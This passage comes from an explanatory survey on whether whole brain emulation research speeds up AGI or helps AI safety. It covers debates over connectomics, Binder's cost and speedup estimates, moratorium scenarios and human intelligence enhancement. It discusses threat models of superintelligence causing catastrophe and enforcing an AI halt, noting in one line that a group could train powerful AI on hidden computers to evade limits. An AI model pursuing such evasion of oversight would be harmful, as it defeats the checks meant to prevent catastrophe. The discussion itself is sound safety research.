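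Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, added in the comments that copying a brain without understanding it would be far too slow. He pointed out that the fastest modern computer can't simulate a chip's individual transistors quickly enough to play the 1972 game *Pong* in real time. Programmers reproduce old games by understanding their logic instead of simulating the transistors.

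If this is right, it undermines Hanson's 1994 argument that people could port a brain to a computer without knowing how it thinks. But the comparison may be too harsh, because most emulation researchers want to simplify the neurons, as the Fudan University team did, though nobody knows how much they can leave out.

The author, who is not a neuroscientist and had formed these opinions recently, listed several ways the argument could fail. AI developers might find partial emulations harder to use than the author expects. An emulation without learning might be both easy and useful. Or a company might already have found the brain's dangerous algorithms but not finished building an AI from them. An emulation project would then have few secrets left to reveal, and racing to finish it by adding a map of a human brain might be worthwhile. The author also said that connectomics, the mapping of the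 brain's wiring, might do more good than harm, but believed this only "a little bit".

### Byrnes: mapping the drives

Byrnes had argued since 2023 that connectomics would help reduce the risk from AI. He agreed with most of the 2026 essay, including its main point that an organisation set on making true human emulations would produce dangerous knowledge on the way. If someone announced a plan for emulation research without giving details, he would guess, without much confidence, that it was harmful. But he wanted to judge each kind of research by what people could learn from it.

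His case for mapping depends on dividing the brain into a cortex that learns and a set of innate drives centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem. AI developers would most like to know how the cortex learns. Byrnes thinks the cortex uses much the same learning machinery throughout, so researchers can study it in small samples, and they have already published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex alone. A map of the whole brain would add little to that work. Because the map would be a snapshot, it might show what an animal had learned, but not how the animal worked out something new.

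Another reader made a similar point about language models. A model's developers can look up every number inside it but still don't have a theory of how it thinks.

The drives are much harder to study in samples. Byrnes describes a tangle of a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with its own job, such as tracking loneliness. Laboratories work out about ten groups a year, and at that rate 3,000 would take 300 years. A wiring map could help researchers choose which groups to study first, though it wouldn't reveal which ones produce compassion.

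Byrnes expects people to learn how to build brain-like AI before they learn how to give it good motives, which makes research on the drives behind compassion urgent. Developers don't need to understand compassion to build such an AI, so safety researchers will have to do this work.

The essay's author had three replies. The most direct was that a map of the whole brain includes the cortex. Publishing a mouse map would make a partial emulation easier to build, and a human map might reveal something mouse research had missed.

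The author also doubted that research could be both safe and sufficient, because work that avoids the question of how intelligence operates probably can't show whether an intelligent machine would keep its values as it changed itself. Byrnes thought this standard was too strict, since every generation hands the world to its children without proof of what they will do with it, but the author answered that the children are at least human.

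The last reply questioned whether to trust safety researchers, who have often said that their work would speed up AI only slightly while helping safety a lot. The author thought the results had been bad, and compared the situation to a used-car lot that probably has a good car, though the buyer can't tell which one it is. Byrnes called this an overreaction. He thought funders should give the harm of speeding up AI a weight that was "high but not infinite", and that they still had to examine each case.

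The two also disagree about how much time there is. The author thinks AGI is more likely than not to be over twenty years away, so delay is very valuable. Byrnes puts the chance of that somewhat below half, yet his plan would produce a rudimentary human map in about 2040, or in 2050 or later if money is short, followed by years of analysis. If AI can replace AI researchers in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, the map will come too late to help or to do harm. The map matters mainly if AI progress stalls or governments halt it, and those are also the cases in which a leak about the cortex would take away the most time for safety work.

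A project could address the author's first objection by mapping only the hypothalamus and brainstem. That would probably be the safest part of connectomics to fund, but it would do very little to bring human emulation closer.

### Money for the brain's algorithm

AI developers already have one large wiring map to learn from. MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Moonshot Effort to Finally Figure Out the Brain* describes a $100 million programme that an American intelligence research agency launched to reverse-engineer part of the cortex. The name MICrONS stands for Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks, so helping AI was planned from the start. In April 2025, the Allen Institute's *The Digital Brain* reported that over seven years the team had mapped one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, including half a billion synapses and about four kilometres of nerve fibre, and had recorded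 how its cells fired.

The programme mainly produced an excellent dataset, not a new kind of AI. This supports Byrnes's view that wiring alone teaches AI developers little, but it is only one case, and there may be more to learn from it.

Flourish, a company started in 2025 by neuroscientist Thomas Reardon and former Amazon executive Rob Williams, is now making a bigger attempt. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the company had raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, with about a fifth of the money from Jeff Bezos. The founders want to build an AI that learns as efficiently as a brain, not to copy any particular person. They want it to run on 50 watts or less, when a single chip in an AI training cluster uses over 600. Reardon points out that a baby learns a language from a couple of hundred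 thousand utterances, whereas a language model has to be trained on almost everything people have written.

The company's neuroscientists plan to search for the method with their own electron microscopes. They are focusing on cortical columns, small structures in the cortex that one of them considers the brain's basic unit of computation.

So far Flourish has shown that it can raise money and hire good people. According to *Jeff Bezos Is Funding a Wild Hunt for the Brain's 'Core Algorithm'* (2026), the founders had not yet worked out how to build such a system. They had about two dozen researchers by the end of March, and their microscopes hadn't arrived. SiliconANGLE reports that the company expects a breakthrough within five years and, before then, plans to release a model that keeps learning on people's own devices. By December 2026 Flourish appeared to have published no results and released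 no model.

Flourish is good evidence for the essay's claim that AI developers would probably be quick to use a powerful partial emulation, because investors are paying for a brain algorithm before anyone has found one. According to the essay, a second group, Astera Neuro, has a similar plan and similar funding. Some of Flourish's funding is weaker evidence of outside confidence than it looks, because Reardon is a venture partner at Lux Capital, one of the main investors named in Bloomberg Law's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026).

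But the funding doesn't show that the brain has an algorithm worth copying, or that emulation researchers would be the ones to find it. Flourish has its own laboratory and more money than most of those researchers. If it succeeds without their help, their work won't have caused the harm, although cheaper brain maps and better neuron models would make its search easier.

The company's success would matter a great deal for safety. The electricity that supplies a one-gigawatt data centre could power 20 million 50-watt machines. These machines would be neuromorphic AI, and nothing in the company's stated aims would give them human motives.

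### What AI has taken from neuroscience so far

Researchers disagree about how much AI owes to the study of the brain. Zador, Richards and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, call neuroscience an important driver of AI's progress and urge more investment in research that combines the two. Their group included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, so the claim didn't come only from neuroscientists, but the paper was also an appeal for funding. Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, concluded that the brain had loosely inspired AI researchers, but that ideas had mostly passed from AI to neuroscience.

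Two examples support Gershman's view. In temporal-difference learning, a program improves its predictions of reward by comparing each one with the next. Richard Sutton developed the method from behavioural psychology and the mathematics of planning, nearly a decade before neuroscientists reported in 1997 that the brain's dopamine signals fitted the same pattern. Convolutional networks, which transformed image recognition, are a better example of neuroscience helping AI, because the visual cortex partly inspired their design. But they reuse the same connection strengths at every point in an image, which real neurons almost certainly don't do.

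Neuroscience and AI have since grown further apart. David Sussillo, one of Zador's co-authors, has worked in both fields. His *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026) traces how they diverged and where they might meet again.

This record counts against the idea that any advance in neuroscience quickly speeds up AI. It doesn't refute the 2026 essay, whose author agrees that little has passed from one field to the other. The author thinks this is because neuroscientists haven't yet discovered much that AI developers could use, but AI might equally not need anything from the brain. Both explanations fit the past, and nobody can tell which is right unless somebody works out how neurons learn over hours and days.

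### Binder's estimate: about a day

In April 2026, Binder tried to quantify the danger in an appendix to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* by estimating how much sooner AGI would arrive if someone spent $100 million on emulation beforehand.

The calculation starts with F, the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience. If AGI is T years away, neuroscience as a whole brings it forward by roughly F × T years. An investment I then gets credit for its share of all the relevant neuroscience spending over that period, which is S a year for T years:

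time saved = F × T × I/(S × T) = F × I/S

The length of the wait cancels out, because a longer wait leaves more progress for neuroscience to contribute to but also makes $100 million a smaller part of the total.

To estimate F, Binder classified the main advances in deep learning by how much they owed to neuroscience. Neuroscience's share was 20% over the field's whole history, on a generous count, about 5% over the past fifteen years, and almost zero over the past five. Spending also suggests a low figure, since the world spends $100–200 billion a year on AI research and development and only $2–4 billion on neuroscience that deals with computation. If neuroscience contributed much more than its roughly 2% share of spending, AI companies would be making an enormous mistake by not funding more of it. Binder settled on an average of 3% for F but thought zero was the most likely value.

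| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| $100 million as a share of a year's relevant neuroscience | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| How much sooner AGI arrives | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

The high case also allows for a single great discovery. If neuroscience has a 20% chance each decade of supplying a missing idea that saves five years, the average saving is one year per decade, or 10%.

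If 1,000 people work on AI safety, losing 0.8 days means losing about two researcher-years of work. That is a tiny loss, but the estimate is rough. Binder describes the appendices as less polished than the main text and mostly written by Claude. The calculation uses $2–4 billion for yearly spending on relevant neuroscience in one step and $1–2 billion in the next. Using the higher range throughout would halve the result.

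The calculation also assumes that money spent on emulation is no more useful to AI developers than other spending on this kind of neuroscience. That would conflict with the 2026 essay's argument, because a full emulation has to reproduce the brain's learning rules, which ordinary neuroscience can ignore. If emulation money were ten times as useful to AI developers, the central estimate would rise to about eight days, which is still small.

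Funding a project all the way to a human emulation would bring AGI forward by much more. Schons's optimistic budget for one is tens of billions of dollars. At Binder's central rate, $30 billion would bring AGI forward by about seven months, and at the 10% rate by two years. Binder's one-day estimate is therefore compatible with the essay's warning. The first $100 million does little harm or good because it leaves a human emulation far away.

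The seven-month estimate may be too high, since the formula wasn't meant for sums that large. Much of the $30 billion would also pay for microscopes and for correcting the map, and if Byrnes is right, that work would teach AI developers little. Research into how neurons learn would be the most dangerous part of the budget, but an emulation would need it to think for longer than a few minutes.

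## 2025–2026: Emulation after AGI or during a halt

On most current forecasts, AGI will exist long before a human emulation does, which rules out emulation as the safer machine to build first. But an AGI could do much of the remaining research, so emulations might follow soon afterwards and help people deal with superintelligence. Binder concluded in the April 2026 memo that also contains the one-day estimate that such emulations would arrive too late and cost too much to matter, except perhaps if governments halted AI development.

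### From AGI to the first emulation

An AGI could trace neurons, plan experiments and write simulation software far faster than people can, but it would still have to wait for cells to grow and for chemicals to soak into tissue. Binder divides the remaining work into three stages.

| Stage | What takes the time | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Learning how neurons change | Growing neurons for two to four rounds of experiments | 3–12 |
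| Testing on a mouse | Scanning a mouse brain, running the emulation, comparing it with real behaviour, fixing mistakes | 2–4 |
| Scanning a human | Preparing, imaging and reconstructing the brain | 2–4 |

The shortest times for the stages add up to seven months and the longest to twenty. Binder gives about six months as a very optimistic total and thinks more than a year is more realistic. The stages can overlap very little, because a mouse emulation reveals little until researchers know how its synapses change, and a careful team wouldn't destroy a human brain with a method that had never worked on a mouse. Anthropic's six-week training delay is shorter than any of these stages.

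For the first stage, laboratories would grow neurons from stem cells, which takes one to three months. They would stimulate each neuron, wait, fix it chemically and measure its molecules. Measuring destroys the neuron, so each one can be measured only once. Nobody knows how many measurements it would take to work out the rules. If the brain has 1,000 types of neuron and each type needs 1,000 measurements, the million measurements would cost about $100 million. A hundred million measurements would cost $5–10 billion, more than Binder's estimate for the human scan.

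An AGI might simulate the molecules instead of waiting for real neurons to mature, which it couldn't speed up much. Simulation now costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per measurement, but an AGI could improve the methods. Researchers would still want at least one batch of real neurons to check the simulated rules.

Scanning a human brain depends mostly on having enough microscopes. Binder expects a year-long scan of swollen tissue to need about 16,000, so a three-month scan would need 64,000. Manufacturers now make a few hundred comparable microscopes a year. Binder thinks factories could produce enough because the instruments are fairly simple, and doubts that even a superintelligence would find a fundamentally better method. The scan must capture details about 15 nanometres across throughout 1,200 cubic centimetres of tissue, and no known scanner can do this in a living brain. However,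 Binder admits to not having looked very hard for alternatives.

### Five times human speed

Binder's estimate of the hardware depends mainly on memory. A model that can learn has to store about 20 bytes for each of the brain's 170 trillion synapses, or 3.5 million gigabytes. An H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia, holds 80 gigabytes:

3.5 million gigabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes per chip ≈ 44,000 chips

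Binder rounds this to 40,000 chips. Leaving out the weakest synapses might reduce the number to 20,000, which is the central estimate, or even 10,000, but nobody has tested whether a detailed brain model would still work without them. At about $2 an hour to rent a chip, one emulation would cost about $40,000 an hour, with a range of $20,000 to $80,000. These figures assume an efficient program that updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it. Updating every synapse 10,000 times a second would take 400,000 to a million chips.

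The program simulates the neurons in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, or 100 microseconds. With 20,000 chips, each chip handles 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds to calculate a step. To run at N times human speed, the computer has to finish each step in 100/N microseconds, including the time spent exchanging signals between chips.

| Speed | Time for each step | Left for exchanging signals |
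|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 100 microseconds | 89 microseconds |
| 5 times | 20 microseconds | 9 microseconds |
| 10 times | 10 microseconds | None |
| 1,000 times | 0.1 microseconds | None |

Adding chips would shorten the 11 microseconds but raise the cost. At a hundred times human speed, a whole step lasts one microsecond, about the time a message takes to travel from one computer to another and back. Binder therefore expects a top speed of about five times human speed. At that speed, a four-year lead would provide 20 subjective years, rather than Salamon and Shulman's 4,000.

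The slow speed also makes testing slow. The developers would have to run the emulation for more than ten weeks to find out how an emulated person behaves after a year of work, and Binder's three stages leave no time for this.

At top speed, an hour of an emulation's thinking costs $8,000, forty times what Binder assumes for a senior professional. The gap with AI is much larger, since a language model can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents, while an emulation would need several hours at that rate. A project using 1% of the AI chips that Binder expected to exist at the end of 2026 could run 20 emulations. Together they would live through 100 subjective years per calendar year, at a cost of about $7 billion. Hiring 100 senior professionals for a year would cost about $40 million.

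Hardware designed for brain emulation could be much faster and cheaper, and an AGI might design it. But an AGI could also design better hardware for AI, so emulations might stay just as far behind. Another way to cut the cost would be to train a smaller network to imitate the emulation. Binder thinks this might work for a few seconds of behaviour, but imitating how a person changes over ten years could require a ten-year recording. At five times human speed, the recording would take two years and cost about $700 million, and an emulated person would have to live through those ten years to provide the training data.

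### What only an emulation could do

Since AI could do almost any job more cheaply, emulations would be useful only for work that needed a particular person or a mind with human values. The most familiar proposal is to have emulations of trusted people supervise AI. Binder doubts that an emulation would deserve more trust than an AI, because researchers can see more of what happens inside language models and have put far more effort into training and testing them. An emulation whose learning rules were slightly wrong might also be "effectively drunk or insane", much as drugs or lack of sleep can change a person's judgement.

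The second point is stronger than the first. An emulation is also software, so its makers could read every number in it. All the effort spent on AI also did not prevent the incidents that led OpenAI to pause training in 2026.

Researchers might instead study an emulation as a working example of human values. Binder points out that they can already interview living people, run experiments with them and question language models trained on nearly everything people have written. An emulation would add something only for questions such as how a person's values would change over centuries of reflection, and such changes are also the hardest to emulate faithfully.

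The most ambitious plan is to enhance an emulation until it becomes a superintelligence that still has human values. But AI would already be ahead and easier to improve, so this plan could work only if everybody else stopped improving AI. The philosopher Bradford Saad used to think emulation might help with alignment but became pessimistic, partly because emulation now seems very unlikely to arrive in time.

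### What nine days are worth

Binder therefore tried to estimate what early spending on emulation would be worth if the world agreed to a moratorium, an enforced halt to the development of more capable AI. If AGI is ten years away, for example, Binder guesses that everything the field does before then will save two months of work afterwards, and that $100 million would pay for 15% of what the field does. Spending that much before AGI might then bring the first emulation forward by 0.3 months, or nine days.

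Suppose the moratorium has the same chance h of collapsing each month. The chance that it lasts for t months is exp(−ht). If an emulation takes T months to build, finishing it Δ months sooner raises the chance of having it before the collapse by

exp(−h(T − Δ)) − exp(−hT) ≈ Δh × exp(−hT)

when Δ is small. If h is close to zero, the moratorium will almost certainly last long enough anyway. If h is large, it will probably collapse too soon in either case. To find the value of h at which extra speed matters most, differentiate with respect to h:

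Δ × exp(−hT) × (1 − hT) = 0, so h = 1/T

The gain is then Δ/(eT), where e ≈ 2.718. With Δ = 0.3 months and T = 12 months, it is 0.3/(2.718 × 12), or about 0.9%.

| Average length of the moratorium | Chance that it lasts 12 months | Added chance from finishing nine days sooner |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2% | 0.2% |
| 12 months | 37% | 0.9% |
| 5 years | 82% | 0.4% |
| 50 years | 98% | 0.05% |

Because the moratorium is unlikely to have the ideal length, Binder uses 0.3% and multiplies it by three more guesses. There is a 10% chance that emulations are useful in principle, a 10% chance that the world then agrees to a moratorium, and a reduction in risk of 10 percentage points if emulations arrive before it collapses:

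0.3% × 10% × 10% × 10 percentage points = 0.0003 percentage points

So $100 million would prevent a catastrophe about three times in a million.

Only T is based on anything like an engineering estimate. The result is proportional to each of the other guesses, so raising both 10% chances to 50% makes it 25 times as large. Using the best-case 0.9% as well brings it to about 0.02 percentage points. If the money also saved three months instead of nine days, the reduction would be about a quarter of a percentage point, which many people would consider a bargain. But for the reduction to be that large, all of those guesses would have to be too low. Δ could easily be too high, since Binder expects early funding to achieve almost nothing if AGI is less than five years away.

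With eight billion people alive, a three-in-a-million reduction in the risk of a catastrophe that could kill everyone would save about 24,000 lives on average, at roughly $4,000 each. Binder's conclusion that the spending is probably not cost-effective therefore makes sense only in comparison with other ways of reducing the same risk. Binder also found that smaller sums are more cost-effective, because $10 million would gain half as much time as $100 million.

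However, the calculation leaves out how much the spending would speed up AI, which Binder put at 0.8 days for the same $100 million. If a year of extra preparation lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, losing 0.8 days raises it by about 22 in a million, seven times the benefit. Binder thought the most likely effect on AI was zero, in which case the spending would not add this risk. But the benefit is so small that even a slight speedup could outweigh it.

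The memo drew little criticism. One reader agreed that emulation was a bad investment and advised Binder to explain how AI had helped write the text, because readers tend to dismiss work that looks machine-written.

### A halt that lasts for decades

Binder's result concerns money spent before AGI, so it doesn't show that emulations would be useless during a halt. If a moratorium lasted fifty years, nine days would hardly matter, but emulations might still be very important because they wouldn't have to compete with more capable AI.

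The twelve-month building time also assumes that an AGI exists and that the moratorium lets it do the research. Governments that halted AI because they didn't trust it might refuse, and with good reason, since an emulation built by an untrustworthy AI would be a poor choice to supervise that AI. If the halt began before AGI, building an emulation would take until the late 2040s even on Schons's optimistic dates, and extra funding could then save years instead of days. With T = 22 years and Δ = 2 years, the largest possible gain is about 3%.

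Support for a long halt has grown. Roussel and colleagues cite the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, which calls for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, ban dangerous research and check that members complied. They acknowledge that the political will doesn't yet exist.

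A halt on advanced AI need not stop the biological research that emulation depends on. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), countries could still use narrow AI systems for biology and medicine. These would presumably include programs that trace neurons. Countries could lift the halt once they had good reason to believe that advanced AI wouldn't cause a catastrophe.

It is much less clear how long such a halt would last. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that without the threat of force, some states would break a treaty and press on. If so, a voluntary moratorium would have a high h. The next table shows the chance that a halt lasts long enough for three kinds of help to arrive, again assuming a constant risk of collapse. The last column counts from the birth of the first enhanced children, who would need 20 to 25 years to become working researchers.

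| Average length of the halt | Emulation built with AGI (1 year) | Emulation built without AGI (22 years) | Genetically enhanced researchers (25 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 82% | 1% | 1% |
| 20 years | 95% | 33% | 29% |
| 50 years | 98% | 64% | 61% |

Running emulations would also make a halt harder to enforce. By Binder's figures, each emulation needs 10,000 to 40,000 AI chips, the same chips that a limit on AI training has to control. Inspectors would have to let the owner keep them and make sure they ran only emulations. If the agreement collapsed, the owner would have a large cluster ready for training AI.

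### Smarter people instead of copied ones

Many of those who want a long halt would use it to make people smarter. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make the case in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They believe aligning a superintelligence is possible, but that people aren't good enough at telling a real solution from one that only seems to work. They compare today's researchers to alchemists, who were often convinced they were close to making gold. Alchemists could survive their mistakes, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect a mistake with superintelligence to kill everyone.

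If they are right, extra calendar time alone is worth very little. *Upgrading the AI Safety Community* quotes Yudkowsky's guess that ordinary researchers, given a hundred years, would still choose "a plausible-sounding non-solution". On that view, even a century-long moratorium would produce almost no useful work unless researchers' efforts first became more useful.

Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people a step or two smarter than Einstein would notice when they were fooling themselves. Such people would be "pre-aligned" because they would have ordinary human brains and emotions. They would need to be smart enough to design a safe superintelligence but wouldn't have to become one. Enhancing people modestly avoids much of the danger of enhancing an emulation repeatedly, since smaller changes leave less room for values to drift. It also avoids relying on an AI to solve alignment. Yudkowsky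 and Soares think an AI able to do that would already be dangerous, and that people couldn't check its answer.

*Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, on the same website, lists research on several methods, including choosing among embryos, editing their genes, editing the genes in adults' brains and connecting brains to computers. Evolution seems to be an obstacle, because a simple change that made people cleverer without any drawback should already have spread. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* calls this Algernon's law and suggests some ways around it, such as selecting for intelligence more strongly than evolution did, or using materials that evolution never had, like metal wires and radios.

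Soares has also suggested emulation as an alternative to building AGI from scratch, so the two plans aren't rivals in principle. Biological enhancement has the advantage that it doesn't require knowing how to run a brain's learning rules on a computer, which *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default* identifies as the dangerous knowledge. Enhanced people also can't copy themselves, so a single group would find it harder to take over. But an emulation project could choose an adult whose character was already known, while parents and scientists would have to wait decades to see how children from enhanced embryos turned out.

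The most common objection is that enhancement is too slow. In the discussion of *HIA and X-risk part 2* (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification), one commenter wrote that enhancement would clearly take much longer than superintelligence. The reply was that there was quite a good chance of having enough time, and that brain implants or signalling molecules might work much faster than changes to embryos. Yudkowsky and Soares accept the objection if AI development isn't halted. They say enhanced researchers would need years or decades and couldn't win a race against the AI industry, so they want to shut down the AI companies first.

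*New cause area* argues for starting early even if AGI is likely within 15 years. It estimates that having enhancement in 40 years instead of 50 would cut the total risk by about one percentage point. If AGI has the same chance of arriving each year and even odds of arriving within 15 years, the chance that it still hasn't arrived is 16% after 40 years and 10% after 50. Speeding up enhancement by ten years would raise the chance of having it before AGI by about 6 percentage points. To cut the total risk by one point, enhancement would have to lower the danger by about 17 points in those cases. That is optimistic but not absurd, and it depends on speeding up the research by a whole decade.

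Cleverer people might also build dangerous AI sooner. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, answers this objection with a "reversal test". Making people less intelligent presumably wouldn't reduce the risk, and it would be an odd coincidence if today's level of intelligence were the safest, so making people more intelligent probably would reduce it. The first premise is weak, because a less intelligent humanity might take centuries longer to invent AGI, or never do so. Someone worried about clever AI developers could therefore reasonably say that making people less intelligent would reduce the risk.

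In a race, enhancement helps only if it improves safety research more than AI research, or persuades more people to stop. During a halt, safety researchers gain more because the agreement keeps AI research from using the extra intelligence. But a clever enough group might learn to train powerful AI on a few hidden computers, which limits on large clusters wouldn't prevent. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that makes their agreement harder to verify, and the halt would depend more on that ban as people became more intelligent.
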